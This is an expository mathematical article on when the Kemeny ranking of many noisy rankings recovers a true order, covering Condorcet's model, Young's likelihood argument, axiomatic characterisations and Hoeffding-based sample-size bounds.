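# When the Kemeny ranking of many noisy orderings recovers the true order

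## The Kemeny ranking and what it means to recover a true order

The Kemeny ranking of a collection of rankings is the ordering that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with them. John Kemeny introduced it in 1959, and it is now probably the best-known method of rank aggregation, the task of combining several rankings of the same items into one. In *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, Peters (2026) mentions applications such as meta search engines and merging university rankings.

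Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, usually treats the input rankings as preferences, so there is no correct outcome to find. But rankings can also be imperfect judgments about a true order. If several judges rank ten essays by quality, each will make mistakes, and the hope is that combining their rankings cancels the mistakes. Condorcet reasoned this way about voters in the eighteenth century, and Peyton Young later showed that under Condorcet's model of error the Kemeny ranking is the maximum likelihood estimate, the order that makes the observed votes most probable. Whether the mistakes cancel as more rankings are added depends on the kind of mistake, because adding judges won't correct an error they all share, such as overrating long essays.

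### A small example by hand

Suppose we observe m rankings of n items, each without ties. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that they put in opposite orders. It is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items that turns one ranking into the other. It runs from 0, for identical rankings, to n(n − 1)/2, for a ranking and its reverse. A Kemeny ranking is one with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the m observed rankings, and there may be several.

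Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, give an example with eleven rankings of three items:

| Number of rankings | Order |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, b |

The candidate order a, b, c matches four of the rankings exactly. The two rankings with b, a, c differ from it on one pair. The three with b, c, a put both b and c ahead of a, so each is at distance 2, and the two with c, a, b are also at distance 2. The total distance is 4·0 + 2·1 + 3·2 + 2·2 = 12. The totals for all six possible orders are as follows.

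| Candidate | Total distance |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 12 |
| b, a, c | 13 |
| b, c, a | 14 |
| a, c, b | 19 |
| c, a, b | 20 |
| c, b, a | 21 |

The Kemeny ranking is therefore a, b, c, by a narrow margin. Caragiannis and colleagues chose these numbers because methods based on position give a different answer. Item b comes first in five rankings and a in only four, and b's average position is also better (1.73 against 1.91). But Kemeny's rule puts a ahead of b because six of the eleven rankings do.

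### The total distance as a sum over pairs

Write N_ij for the number of observed rankings that put i before j. A candidate that puts i before j disagrees on that pair with exactly N_ji of the m rankings, so

```
total distance = sum of N_ji over all pairs that the candidate orders i before j
```

In the example, N_ba = 5, N_ca = 5 and N_cb = 2, so the total for the order a, b, c is 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, as before. The Kemeny ranking depends only on these counts. For instance, adding one ranking together with its exact reverse raises N_ij and N_ji by one for every pair. This raises every order's total by the same amount, so the Kemeny ranking doesn't change.

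Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, splits the sum further. On each pair, every candidate pays at least the smaller of the two counts. A candidate that goes against the majority pays the larger count, and the difference between the two is the majority's margin. Hence

```
total distance = sum over all pairs of min(N_ij, N_ji)
               + sum of the margins of the majorities that the candidate reverses
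```

The first sum is the same for every candidate. In the example it is 12. The margins are 1 for a over b, 1 for a over c and 7 for b over c. The order a, c, b reverses only the majority for b over c, so its total is 12 + 7 = 19.

A ranking is a Condorcet order if it orders every pair the way a majority of voters do, with no tied votes. If a Condorcet order exists, it is the unique Kemeny ranking. It reverses no majority, so its total equals the first sum, which is the smallest total possible. Any other ranking orders at least one pair differently, so it reverses at least one majority, whose margin is at least 1, and has a larger total.

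*Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) credits versions of this fact to Barbut in 1980 and Truchon in 1998. It also states the fact for blocks of items: if each item in a set A beats each item outside A by a strict majority, then every Kemeny ranking puts all of A first, whatever the majorities within A are. According to *On weakly and strongly popular rankings* (2021), if the majorities contain no cycle, the Kemeny rankings are exactly the orders that respect every strict majority. A tied pair can then go in either order, unless other majorities determine its order.

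Caragiannis and colleagues prove that several methods besides Kemeny's, including Copeland's (which sorts items by their number of pairwise wins), return the Condorcet order whenever there is one. So a proof that many noisy rankings will have the true order as their Condorcet order also proves that Kemeny's rule and these other methods recover it.

### Majority cycles

The lemma does not apply when the majorities form a cycle, which can happen with only three rankings: a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a, so any order must reverse at least one of these majorities. The three observed orders each reverse one and have 4 pairwise disagreements with the votes in total, while the other three orders each reverse two and have 5. All three observed orders are therefore Kemeny rankings, and the votes provide no basis for choosing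 among them.

If the cycle is uneven, Kemeny's rule can still give a single answer. With four copies of a, b, c, three of b, c, a and two of c, a, b, the majorities form the same cycle, with margins of 3 for a over b, 5 for b over c and 1 for c over a. Kemeny's rule overrides the majority with the smallest margin, c over a, so a, b, c is the unique Kemeny ranking. It is not a Condorcet order, since five of the nine rankings put c before a, and whether it is a good guess at the true order depends on how the errors arose.

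Madarasi uses the classical result that majority preferences cannot form a cycle if, for every pair of items, more than two thirds of the rankings agree on the order. Suppose more than two thirds put a before b and more than two thirds put b before c. Then more than one third do both, and so put a before c. Fewer than two thirds can therefore put c before a, so the required majority must put a before c. This rules out cycles of three, and without ties any longer cycle of majorities implies a cycle of three among its items. The three-ranking example has a cycle with splits of exactly two to one, so the bound cannot be lower.

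Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every input. Peters and Madarasi independently proved that it is NP-hard even for three rankings. This hardness does not affect the convergence results, because they concern which ranking has the smallest total distance, not how long a computer takes to find it.

### The true ranking and the noise

Recovery is defined only if we assume a fixed, unknown true ranking and a noise model, which gives the probability of each observed ranking given the true one. We usually also assume that the m rankings are independent draws from the same noise model, so one judge's errors carry no information about another's.

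The Kemeny ranking depends only on the pairwise counts, so in the long run the noise model matters only through the pairwise probabilities p_ij, where p_ij is the probability that one noisy ranking puts i before j. For every pair p_ij + p_ji = 1, and with many independent rankings the fraction N_ij/m comes close to p_ij. The pairwise margin h is the smallest value of p_ij − 1/2 over all pairs in which i truly precedes j, so it describes the hardest pair. If h is positive, then for each pair a single noisy ranking is more likely to be right than wrong. If h is negative, a noisy ranking is more likely to be wrong than right on at least one pair, and collecting more rankings makes a wrong majority on that pair more likely.

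Suppose the true order is a, b, c, and each noisy ranking is one of the four in the first table, with probabilities 4/11, 2/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Then p_ab and p_ac are both 6/11 and p_bc is 9/11, so h is 1/22, or about 0.045. h is positive even though only 36 per cent of the rankings are entirely correct.

Replacing counts with probabilities in the formula for the total distance gives the expected distance between a noisy ranking and a candidate, which is the sum of p_ji over all pairs that the candidate orders i before j. If h is positive, the same proof as for the lemma shows that the true ranking is the unique minimiser of this expected distance. *A Learning Theory of Ranking Aggregation* (Korba, Clemencon and Sibony, 2017) develops a general theory of such minimisers without assuming a particular noise model.

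### Statistical consistency

A rule is statistically consistent if, for every possible true ranking, the probability that its estimate equals the true ranking tends to 1 as m grows. If this didn't have to hold for every true ranking, a rule that ignores the data and always answers a, b, c would count as consistent whenever a, b, c was the true ranking. Caragiannis and colleagues call this property accuracy in the limit.

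For rankings, the usual statistical definition of consistency, convergence in probability, is equivalent to the chance of exact recovery tending to 1. Brand and Hendrey (2019), in *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems*, say an estimator is consistent if, for every neighbourhood of the true value, the chance that the estimate lies inside it tends to 1. An estimate of the average height in a country can meet this definition without ever being exactly right. But any two different rankings are at least one disagreement apart, so the only ranking within distance 1/2 of the truth is the truth. The true ranking is therefore a neighbourhood on its own, and the chance that the estimate equals it must tend to 1.

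Consistency is also easier to prove because the set of possible rankings is finite. Choirat and Seri (2012), in *Estimation in Discrete Parameter Models*, study estimators that optimise an average over a finite set of candidates. The Kemeny ranking is one of these, since it minimises the average distance to the data. For independent draws, they prove consistency assuming only that each candidate's average converges to its expectation and that one candidate is uniquely best in expectation. Uniqueness fails, for example, with two items and p_ab exactly 1/2, where the estimate is equally likely to be either order for every m.

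### Convergence, sample size and the existence of a true order

An estimate may converge and still be useless at any realistic sample size. With two items, the Kemeny ranking is the majority's choice. If p_ab = 0.9, three rankings give the right order with probability 0.97. If p_ab = 0.51, the estimate still converges, but it takes about 6,800 rankings to reduce the chance of error to 5 per cent. With n items, the majority has to be right on all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The number of rankings needed is usually estimated with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent draws strays from its expectation.

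Whether a true order exists is a separate question from convergence and sample size. In *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, Clémençon and Irurozki (2026) start from an arbitrary distribution over rankings, without assuming a true order, and ask when the pairwise probabilities define one. They do if no p_ij equals 1/2 and p_ik is above 1/2 whenever p_ij and p_jk both are, a condition the paper calls strict stochastic transitivity. The distribution then has exactly one Kemeny ranking, in which an item's position is one plus the number of items that are more likely than not to be ranked above it.

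Pairwise majorities can be intransitive even when every p_ij is far from 1/2. Suppose each noisy ranking is a, b, c or b, c, a or c, a, b, with probability 1/3 each. Then p_ab, p_bc and p_ca are all 2/3, but no ranking agrees with all three majorities. The three orders tie for the smallest expected distance, 4/3, and in a large sample each is the Kemeny ranking about a third of the time. This is why h is defined using the true ranking, not just the distance of each p_ij from 1/2. If a, b, c is the true ranking here, h is −1/6.

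The absence of a cycle in the data is weak evidence that a true order exists. If judges rank three items at random, the majorities of a large sample still form a Condorcet order about 91 per cent of the time. Even a transitive set of probabilities may describe the wrong order. If a is truly better than b but a shared bias leads each judge to put b first with probability 0.6, the Kemeny ranking can settle on an order with b ahead of a as m grows. The mistake could not be detected from the rankings, so the assumption that h is positive has to be based on knowledge of how the judges err.

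## Condorcet's voters: equal accuracy on every pair

In a 1785 book on majority decisions, the Marquis de Condorcet assumed that there is a true ranking and that each voter judges every pair of items separately. A voter gets each pair right with the same probability p, between 1/2 and 1, and errors by different voters or on different pairs are independent. So p_ij = p whenever i truly precedes j, and the pairwise margin h is p − 1/2.

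A voter who judges each pair separately can produce a cycle, such as a before b, b before c and c before a. With three items this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is 0.24 if p = 0.6. Kemeny's rule can handle such votes because it uses only the counts N_ij. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, describe the usual way to avoid cycles, in which a voter whose judgments form a cycle discards them and starts again. This gives the Mallows model, for which the Kemeny ranking is also the maximum likelihood estimate.

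### Two items: the jury theorem

With two items, Kemeny's rule is majority voting. By the Condorcet jury theorem, as stated in *Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato, 2011), the probability that the majority is right tends to 1 as the number of voters m grows, even if each voter is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If each voter is right with probability p > 1/2, the share of voters who judge correctly has expectation p and variance p(1 − p)/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this share is 1/2 or less is at most p(1 − p)/(m(p − 1/2)²), which tends to 0 as m grows. If p = 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 voters 98 per cent.

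The majority's choice is also the maximum likelihood estimate. Suppose 8 of 13 voters put a before b. Up to a common factor, the probability of this result is p^8(1 − p)^5 if a is truly first and p^5(1 − p)^8 if b is. The first expression is (p/(1 − p))^3 times the second, or about 3.4 times if p = 0.6. The exponent 3 is the majority's margin, so for a known p, a vote of 8 to 5 is exactly as strong evidence as 502 to 499.

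### Convergence with more items

With n items, the jury theorem applies to each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if every majority is right, the Kemeny ranking is the true one. Let q be the probability that the majority of m voters is right on one pair. Errors on different pairs are independent in this model, so

```
probability that every majority is right = q^(n(n − 1)/2)
```

As m grows, q tends to 1, and so does this power of q. Kemeny's rule is therefore statistically consistent for Condorcet's voters. If p = 0.6, about 65 voters are enough for a 95 per cent chance of ordering two items correctly, and about 230 are enough for ten items, even though ten items make 45 pairs. The second figure is slightly too high, because Kemeny's rule can still find the true ranking when a wrong majority forms part of a cycle.

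### Young's likelihood derivation

Condorcet also wanted to know which ranking is most probable given the votes. He found that if the majorities form an order, that order is the most probable. He also gave a procedure for majorities that form a cycle, but according to Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon's *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, it gives consistent results only for three items. Two centuries later, Young (1988) worked out the general answer in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*.

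Take any candidate ranking r and suppose it is the true one. Let A be the number of agreements between r and the voters' pairwise judgments, and D the number of disagreements. Each agreement is then a correct judgment, with probability p, and each disagreement is an error, with probability 1 − p. Hence

```
probability of the votes, given r = C · p^A · (1 − p)^D
                                  = C · p^(A + D) · ((1 − p)/p)^D
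```

C is a product of binomial coefficients that doesn't depend on r, and A + D is always m·n(n − 1)/2. Only the last factor varies with r, and since p is above 1/2, it shrinks with every disagreement. The most likely ranking is therefore the one with the smallest D. D is the total Kendall tau distance to the votes, so this is the Kemeny ranking. This holds for every p between 1/2 and 1, so we can find the maximum likelihood estimate without knowing how accurate the voters are.

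Young's example has 13 voters and three items. The voters put a over b by 8 to 5, b over c by 11 to 2, and c over a by 7 to 6, so the majorities form a cycle. The table gives the number of agreements with the votes for each of the six candidate rankings, and the probability that it is the true ranking if all six were equally likely before the vote.

| Candidate | Agreements | Probability if p = 0.6 | Probability if p = 0.55 |
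|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 8 + 6 + 11 = 25 | 55.0% | 37.1% |
| b, c, a | 11 + 5 + 7 = 23 | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| b, a, c | 5 + 11 + 6 = 22 | 16.3% | 20.3% |
| c, a, b | 7 + 2 + 8 = 17 | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| a, c, b | 6 + 8 + 2 = 16 | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| c, b, a | 2 + 7 + 5 = 14 | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The Kemeny ranking a, b, c comes first in both columns, and would for any other p above 1/2, but p determines how much confidence the ranking deserves. We can estimate p from the votes by the share of agreements, 25/39 or about 0.64, which is the value that makes the votes most probable if a, b, c is the true ranking. This estimate is likely to be somewhat too high, since we chose the ranking to maximise the agreements.

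### The likeliest ranking and the likeliest best item

Suppose we only want to know which item is best. The probability that a is best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that start with a. If p = 0.6, a has a 56 per cent chance of being best and b has a 41 per cent chance. If p = 0.55, a has a 43.2 per cent chance and b has a 45.2 per cent chance, so b is the item most likely to be best, although the most likely ranking starts with a.

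If x = p/(1 − p), each ranking's probability is proportional to x raised to its number of agreements. So a is ahead when x^25 + x^16 > x^23 + x^22, which holds when p is above about 0.558.

When p is near 1/2, the item most likely to be best is the Borda winner, b. Borda's rule gives an item one point each time a voter puts it before another item, so a scores 8 + 6 = 14, b scores 5 + 11 = 16 and c scores 7 + 2 = 9. When x is close to 1, x^A is approximately 1 + A·ln x, so an item's chance of being best depends on the total agreements of the two rankings that start with it, which is 41 for a, 45 for b and 31 for c. Each total is twice the item's Borda score plus 13, because the two rankings put the other two items in opposite orders, and each of the 13 voters agrees with exactly one of them on that pair.

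This can happen even if there is a Condorcet winner. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon discuss a 60-voter poll from Condorcet in which a beats both b and c by 31 to 29, while b beats c by 37 to 23. Item a is the Condorcet winner and a, b, c is the Condorcet order, but they calculate that b is more likely than a to be the best item if p is below 0.556. The most likely ranking agrees with 99 of the 180 pairwise judgments, which gives an estimate of 0.55 for p, so b is slightly more likely to be best. As Young points out, Condorcet's claim that the majority winner is the item most likely to be best is therefore not true in general.

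Elkind and Shah report a result of Procaccia and colleagues that holds for any number of items. When p is close enough to 1/2, the item most likely to be best is a Borda winner, and when p is close enough to 1, it is the first item of some Kemeny ranking. Elkind and Shah also find a mistake in Young's own calculation, which multiplied the probabilities that an item is better than each of the others, as if these were independent. Multiplying them this way allows the true order to contain cycles. With three items the comparison is still correct, because once one item is first, the other two can go in either order without making a cycle. With four or more it can be wrong. For p close to 1, multiplying the probabilities favours the item whose defeats have the smallest total margin, and this need not be the first item of a Kemeny ranking.

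The conflict between best item and best ranking disappears in large samples. Repeating a poll k times multiplies every exponent by k, so the critical value of x falls to its k-th root. Ten copies of the 13-voter poll would put b ahead only if p were below about 0.506. For a fixed p, the probability of the true ranking tends to 1 as real votes accumulate, so its first item also becomes the most likely best item.

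### When some pairs are easier than others

Condorcet's assumption of equal accuracy is hard to believe. A judge who can't separate the second-best essay from the third-best will probably still see that the best is better than the worst. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon therefore let accuracy rise with distance in the true ranking: a voter orders two items k places apart correctly with probability p(k), where p(1) is above 1/2 and p(k) never falls as k grows. They keep the assumption that judgments on different pairs are independent. The log-likelihood of a ranking r is then, apart from a constant,

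```
sum of N_ij · ln( p(k)/(1 − p(k)) ) over all pairs that r orders i before j,
where k is the number of places between i and j in r
```

If p(k) is constant, every pair has the same weight and the formula gives Kemeny's rule. If p(k) increases with k, votes on items that r places far apart get more weight, and the most likely ranking can differ from the Kemeny ranking.

In Condorcet's 60-voter poll, a small variation in accuracy is enough to make the maximum likelihood estimate differ from the Kemeny ranking, even though the Kemeny ranking is a Condorcet order. The Kemeny ranking a, b, c has two more agreements with the votes than b, a, c. But votes on the pair at opposite ends of a ranking get more weight, and 37 voters agree with b, a, c on that pair (b over c), while only 31 agree with a, b, c (a over c). If voters order neighbours correctly with probability 0.6, b, a, c becomes the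 most likely ranking once p(2), the probability of correctly ordering a pair two places apart, is above about 0.632.

Yet Kemeny's rule still converges to the true order. Every p_ij with i truly before j is at least p(1), so h = p(1) − 1/2 is positive, and in a large enough sample all the majorities are right. The maximum likelihood estimate also converges because, as Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon note, the probability of the true ranking given the votes still tends to 1. The two methods can return different rankings from the same 60 votes, but the probability that they agree tends to 1 as the number of votes grows.

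Whether the Kemeny ranking converges depends only on the pairwise probabilities p_ij, but whether it is the maximum likelihood estimate for every finite set of votes depends on the whole noise model. Two noise models can have the same p_ij and different maximum likelihood estimates. In the Mallows model with three items and p = 0.6, for example, a vote orders neighbours correctly with probability 0.6 and the two end items correctly with probability 0.66, and the Kemeny ranking is the maximum likelihood estimate. If voters instead judge the pairs independently with these same accuracies, the maximum likelihood estimate for Condorcet's poll is b, a, c, which is not the Kemeny ranking.

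If we know the noise model, we still have a reason to prefer the maximum likelihood estimate. Averaged over all possible true rankings, no other method is more likely to return the right one. Kemeny's rule is somewhat less accurate when p(k) varies, but it doesn't require knowing p(k).

### The Condorcet winner criterion

Social choice theorists usually judge voting rules by properties that don't refer to errors. One is the Condorcet winner criterion, which requires a rule to rank the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. This criterion applies to each set of votes separately, and it neither implies statistical consistency nor follows from it.

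Borda's rule fails the criterion on Condorcet's poll, where it puts b first, but it is statistically consistent for Condorcet's voters. The item in true position k has an expected Borda score of (n − k)p + (k − 1)(1 − p) per voter. This falls by 2p − 1 with each position, so in the long run the scores put the items in the true order. This result depends on equal accuracy. If each vote is instead drawn at random, with replacement, from Caragiannis and colleagues' eleven rankings, h is positive and Kemeny's rule converges to a, b, c, while Borda's rule converges to b, a, c.

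A rule can satisfy the Condorcet criterion and still fail to recover the true order. One such rule puts the Condorcet winner first and lists the remaining items from fewest pairwise wins to most. With Condorcet's voters and three items whose true order is a, b, c, it converges to a, c, b.

### Reinforcement

The property that social choice theorists call consistency, or reinforcement, has even less to do with convergence. It requires that if a rule selects overlapping sets of rankings for two separate groups of voters, then it selects exactly the rankings in the overlap when applied to both groups together.

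Kemeny's rule satisfies this condition because a ranking's total distance to all the votes is the sum of its total distances to the two groups' votes. A ranking that has the smallest total distance to each group therefore has the smallest total distance overall. Any ranking that isn't closest to both groups is further from at least one and no closer to the other, so it can't tie.

Reinforcement for rankings does not imply reinforcement for winners. Suppose the 13 voters of Young's example, whose Kemeny ranking is a, b, c, are joined by a second group of 16, in which 6 vote a, c, b, 5 vote c, b, a and 5 vote b, a, c. The second group's majorities also form a cycle, and its Kemeny ranking is a, c, b. Both Kemeny rankings put a first. But among all 29 voters, b beats a by 15 to 14 and c by 16 to 13, and a beats c by 17 to 12, so the Kemeny ranking is b, a, c. This does not violate reinforcement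 for rankings, because the two groups have different Kemeny rankings.

No rule that always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one can avoid such cases. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, prove that a rule for choosing items can't satisfy reinforcement if it selects exactly the unbeaten items whenever there are any. Their argument starts from the three-voter cycle a, b, c; b, c, a; c, a, b. If the rule's choice includes a, which loses to c by 2 to 1, we can add a group of seven, four voting a, c, b and three voting c, a, b. Item a beats both other items in the new group, so the rule selects only a there, and reinforcement requires a to be the only choice of all ten voters. But among the ten, a and c tie 5 to 5 and both beat b, so the rule has to select both. If the rule chooses b or c from the cycle, the same argument works with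 the names changed.

### Young and Levenglick's characterisation

For rankings the two ideas are compatible, and only one rule combines them. The theorem, which appeared in a journal in 1978, concerns rules that select one or more rankings for every set of votes. Young and Levenglick prove that Kemeny's rule is the only such rule with these properties:

- **Neutrality.** The rule treats all items alike, so renaming the items in the votes renames them in the result and changes nothing else.
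- **Reinforcement**, as defined above for rankings.
- **The Condorcet property.** If a majority puts i before j, no selected ranking has j immediately before i. If i and j tie, then a ranking with i immediately before j is selected if and only if the ranking with those two items exchanged is selected too.

This Condorcet property is stronger than the winner criterion. Any ranking that differs from a Condorcet order has some neighbouring pair in the wrong order, so a rule with the property must return only the Condorcet order whenever one exists.

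The proof first shows that such a rule can use only the pairwise margins. If two sets of votes have the same margins and a third has exactly opposite margins, merging the third with either of the others ties every pair, so the rule must select all rankings. By reinforcement, merging all three sets must then give the same selection as the first set alone. By the same reasoning, it must give the same selection as the second alone, so the first two sets have the same selection. The rest of the proof treats the margins as coordinates of a point. Reinforcement makes the region where the rule selects a given ranking convex, and Young and Levenglick then prove that the boundaries between the regions are those of Kemeny's rule.

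They prove a stronger result, which replaces the Condorcet property with a much weaker condition. This condition requires only that an item tied with every other item can change places freely with its neighbours. Three rules then remain: Kemeny's rule, the rule that reverses every Kemeny ranking, and the rule that always selects all rankings. In Condorcet's model these are the maximum likelihood estimates for p above 1/2, p below 1/2 and p equal to 1/2, respectively. Adding the requirement that a society of one voter adopt that voter's ranking leaves only Kemeny's rule. When the goal is to find a true ranking, this requirement is close to assuming that voters are right more often than wrong.

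Young mentions another characterisation, based on a weakened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. This local version requires the rule to keep any block of consecutive items in the selected ranking in the same order when the other items are removed. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon show that their distance-weighted rule can violate it. In a nine-voter poll with neighbour accuracy 0.6 and p(k) = 0.6^(1/k), the most likely ranking of four items is b, a, c, d, but without d it is a, b, c. Including d moves b ahead of a because b beats d by 7 to 2, while a beats d by only 5 to 4.

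### Which rules are maximum likelihood estimators

Any maximum likelihood rule for independent, identically distributed votes satisfies reinforcement, for the same reason that Kemeny's rule does. If the voters are split into two groups, the probability of all the votes is the product of the probabilities of each group's votes, so the log-likelihoods add. If some ranking maximises both groups' log-likelihoods, then the rankings that maximise the sum are exactly those that maximise both.

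A rule that violates reinforcement is therefore not the maximum likelihood estimator for any noise model of this kind. In 2005, Conitzer and Sandholm used such violations to rule out several well-known methods, including Copeland's and ranked pairs. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from the largest margin down and skips any that would complete a cycle.

Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia show in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that a neutral rule is a maximum likelihood estimator if and only if there is a function s(v, r) such that the rule selects the rankings r with the highest total score over the votes v. If the rule is a maximum likelihood estimator, s(v, r) can be the logarithm of the probability of v given r. Conversely, if the rule has such a function s, we can give each vote v a probability proportional to 2^s(v, r) when r is the true ranking. Neutrality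 guarantees that the normalizing constant is the same for every r, so the most likely rankings are those with the highest total score.

For Kemeny's rule, s counts the pairs on which v and r agree. Borda's rule and other methods that award points by position also have such a function, so each is the maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model. Pivato warns that these noise models aren't necessarily plausible. The single transferable vote repeatedly removes the item with the fewest first places. Conitzer and colleagues show that it is a maximum likelihood estimator when there is a limit on the number of voters and we break ties suitably, but not when the number is unlimited.

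Reinforcement alone doesn't make a rule a maximum likelihood estimator, since a rule that ignores the votes and always returns the ranking a, b, c satisfies it. Conitzer and colleagues conjectured that neutrality, reinforcement and a continuity condition are together sufficient. Pivato proves a converse of this type using a condition called overwhelming majority, which says that if one group is large enough compared with another, the smaller group can only break the larger one's ties. However, his theorem requires a rule to treat all possible outcomes alike. When the outcomes are whole rankings, this is a stronger requirement than treating the items alike.

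The properties combine in several ways:

| Rule | Condorcet winner first | Reinforcement for rankings | Maximum likelihood for some noise model | Converges for Condorcet's voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Borda | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Copeland | yes | no | no | yes |
| Ranked pairs | yes | no | no | yes |
| Kemeny reversed | no | yes | yes | no |

Copeland's method and ranked pairs converge to the true ranking because they return the Condorcet order when there is one. So a rule can converge to the true ranking without being the maximum likelihood estimator for any noise model. A rule that is the maximum likelihood estimator for one noise model can also converge to the exact reverse of the true ranking under another.

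### Adding a true order to the axioms

Neutrality, reinforcement and the Condorcet property relate the votes to the selected rankings without referring to a true ranking. People who only want a fair compromise between their tastes could adopt all three. Applied to copies of the same votes, reinforcement implies only that a thousand copies give the same answer as one, not that more data will help.

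To get convergence, we have to add a true ranking and independent voters who share the same p_ij, with h positive. The probability that all the majorities are right then tends to 1. When they are all right, the Condorcet order is the true ranking, and the Condorcet property requires the rule to return it. This proof does not use reinforcement. If h is negative, the axioms do not prevent convergence to a wrong ranking. With p = 0.4 on every pair, Kemeny's rule still satisfies all of them for every set of votes, but it converges to the reverse of the true ranking.

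The proof doesn't need equal accuracy either, or independence between one voter's judgments on different pairs. Condorcet needed both assumptions only for his likelihood calculation.

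## Independent rankings from an arbitrary distribution

Suppose we drop Condorcet's account of how a judge errs and allow any probability distribution over the n! rankings. Some pairs may be much harder to order than others, and a judge's mistakes on different pairs may depend on each other in any way. We assume only that the m rankings are independent draws from the same distribution and that h is positive. Kemeny's rule then recovers the true ranking when there are enough rankings, and the proof shows how many are sufficient.

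### The recovery theorem

Under these assumptions,

```
probability that the true ranking is not the unique Kemeny ranking
    ≤ n(n − 1)/2 · exp(−2mh²)
```

The proof has four steps.

1. Take one pair, with i truly before j. Give each observed ranking a score of 1 if it puts i before j and 0 if it doesn't. The m scores are independent, and each has expectation p_ij, which is at least 1/2 + h.
2. The majority on this pair is wrong or tied only if the average score N_ij/m is at most 1/2, which means that it is at least h below its expectation. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 falls t or more below its expectation with probability at most exp(−2mt²). With t = h, the chance of a wrong or tied majority on this pair is at most exp(−2mh²).
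3. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any majority is wrong or tied is at most n(n − 1)/2 times exp(−2mh²).
4. If no majority is wrong or tied, the true ranking is the Condorcet order, so it is the unique Kemeny ranking.

The bound tends to 0 as m grows with n and h fixed, so Kemeny's rule is statistically consistent for every noise model with positive h.

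The proof uses independence only in step 2, and only between different judges' answers about the same pair. Judgments within one ranking can't all be independent, since a ranking that puts a before b and b before c must also put a before c. Step 3 still holds, because the union bound doesn't require the events to be independent. Independence between judges does matter, because if every judge copies the first one, a thousand rankings carry no more information than one, although h is the same.

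The judges don't have to be equally good, because Hoeffding's inequality also covers independent scores with different expectations. If a panel includes both experts and novices, the theorem still holds with p_ij averaged over the panel.

### How many rankings are enough

To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, we set the bound equal to δ and solve for m:

```
m ≥ ln( n(n − 1)/(2δ) ) / (2h²)
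```

For a failure probability of 5 per cent this gives the following numbers of rankings.

| Items | h = 0.2 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 | 205 | 819 |
| 10 | 86 | 341 | 1,361 |
| 100 | 144 | 576 | 2,301 |
| 1,000 | 202 | 806 | 3,224 |

The margin h affects the number of rankings needed much more than the number of items does. Halving h multiplies the number of rankings by four, while going from 10 items to 1,000 multiplies it by less than 2.4. Greater confidence also takes relatively few extra rankings. With ten items and h = 0.1, reducing the failure probability from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the number needed from 341 to 536.

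These numbers are sufficient for every distribution with the given h, so for most distributions they are higher than necessary. One reason is that Hoeffding's inequality is loose even for a single pair. With two items and h = 0.1, the formula gives 150 rankings, but about 65 are enough.

The union bound is looser when errors on different pairs tend to occur together. Suppose each judge reports the true ranking with probability 0.6 and its exact reverse with probability 0.4. Every p_ij is 0.6, so h is 0.1, and the formula requires 341 rankings for ten items. But the majorities are either all right or all wrong, as if there were only one pair, so about 65 rankings are enough for any number of items.

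The formula also treats every pair as if it were as hard to order as the hardest pair. In the Plackett–Luce model, a judge picks items one at a time from best to worst, choosing each remaining item i with probability proportional to its strength w_i. This gives p_ij = w_i/(w_i + w_j). With ten items, each 1.5 times as strong as the next, neighbours have p_ij = 0.6, items two places apart have 0.69 and items three places apart have 0.77. If we apply Hoeffding's inequality to each pair with its own margin and add up the error bounds, 260 rankings are enough, and nearly all of the total comes from the nine neighbouring pairs.

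### A better exponent

Korba and colleagues prove a similar theorem with a better exponent. In place of Hoeffding's 2h² they have

```
α = (1/2) · ln( 1/(1 − 4h²) )
```

We can derive it by counting. Let m be odd, and let p be the probability that one ranking gets a given pair right. The probability that exactly k of the m rankings get it right is C(m, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(m − k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k rankings out of m. If k is less than m/2, this is at most C(m, k)·(p(1 − p))^(m/2), because p is larger than 1 − p. The numbers C(m, k) with k below m/2 add up to 2^(m − 1), so

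```
probability of a wrong majority ≤ (1/2) · (4p(1 − p))^(m/2)
                                ≤ (1/2) · (1 − 4h²)^(m/2)
                                = (1/2) · exp(−αm)
```

The union bound then gives a total failure probability of at most n(n − 1)/4 · exp(−αm).

Expanding the logarithm gives α = 2h² + 4h⁴ + …, so α is larger than 2h², but only slightly when h is small. The table gives the number of rankings each method requires for ten items and a failure probability of 5 per cent. The last column is restricted to odd numbers.

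| h | 2h² | α | Rankings, Hoeffding | Rankings, exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 1,361 | 1,217 |
| 0.1 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 | 341 | 301 |
| 0.2 | 0.0800 | 0.0872 | 86 | 71 |
| 0.4 | 0.3200 | 0.5108 | 22 | 13 |

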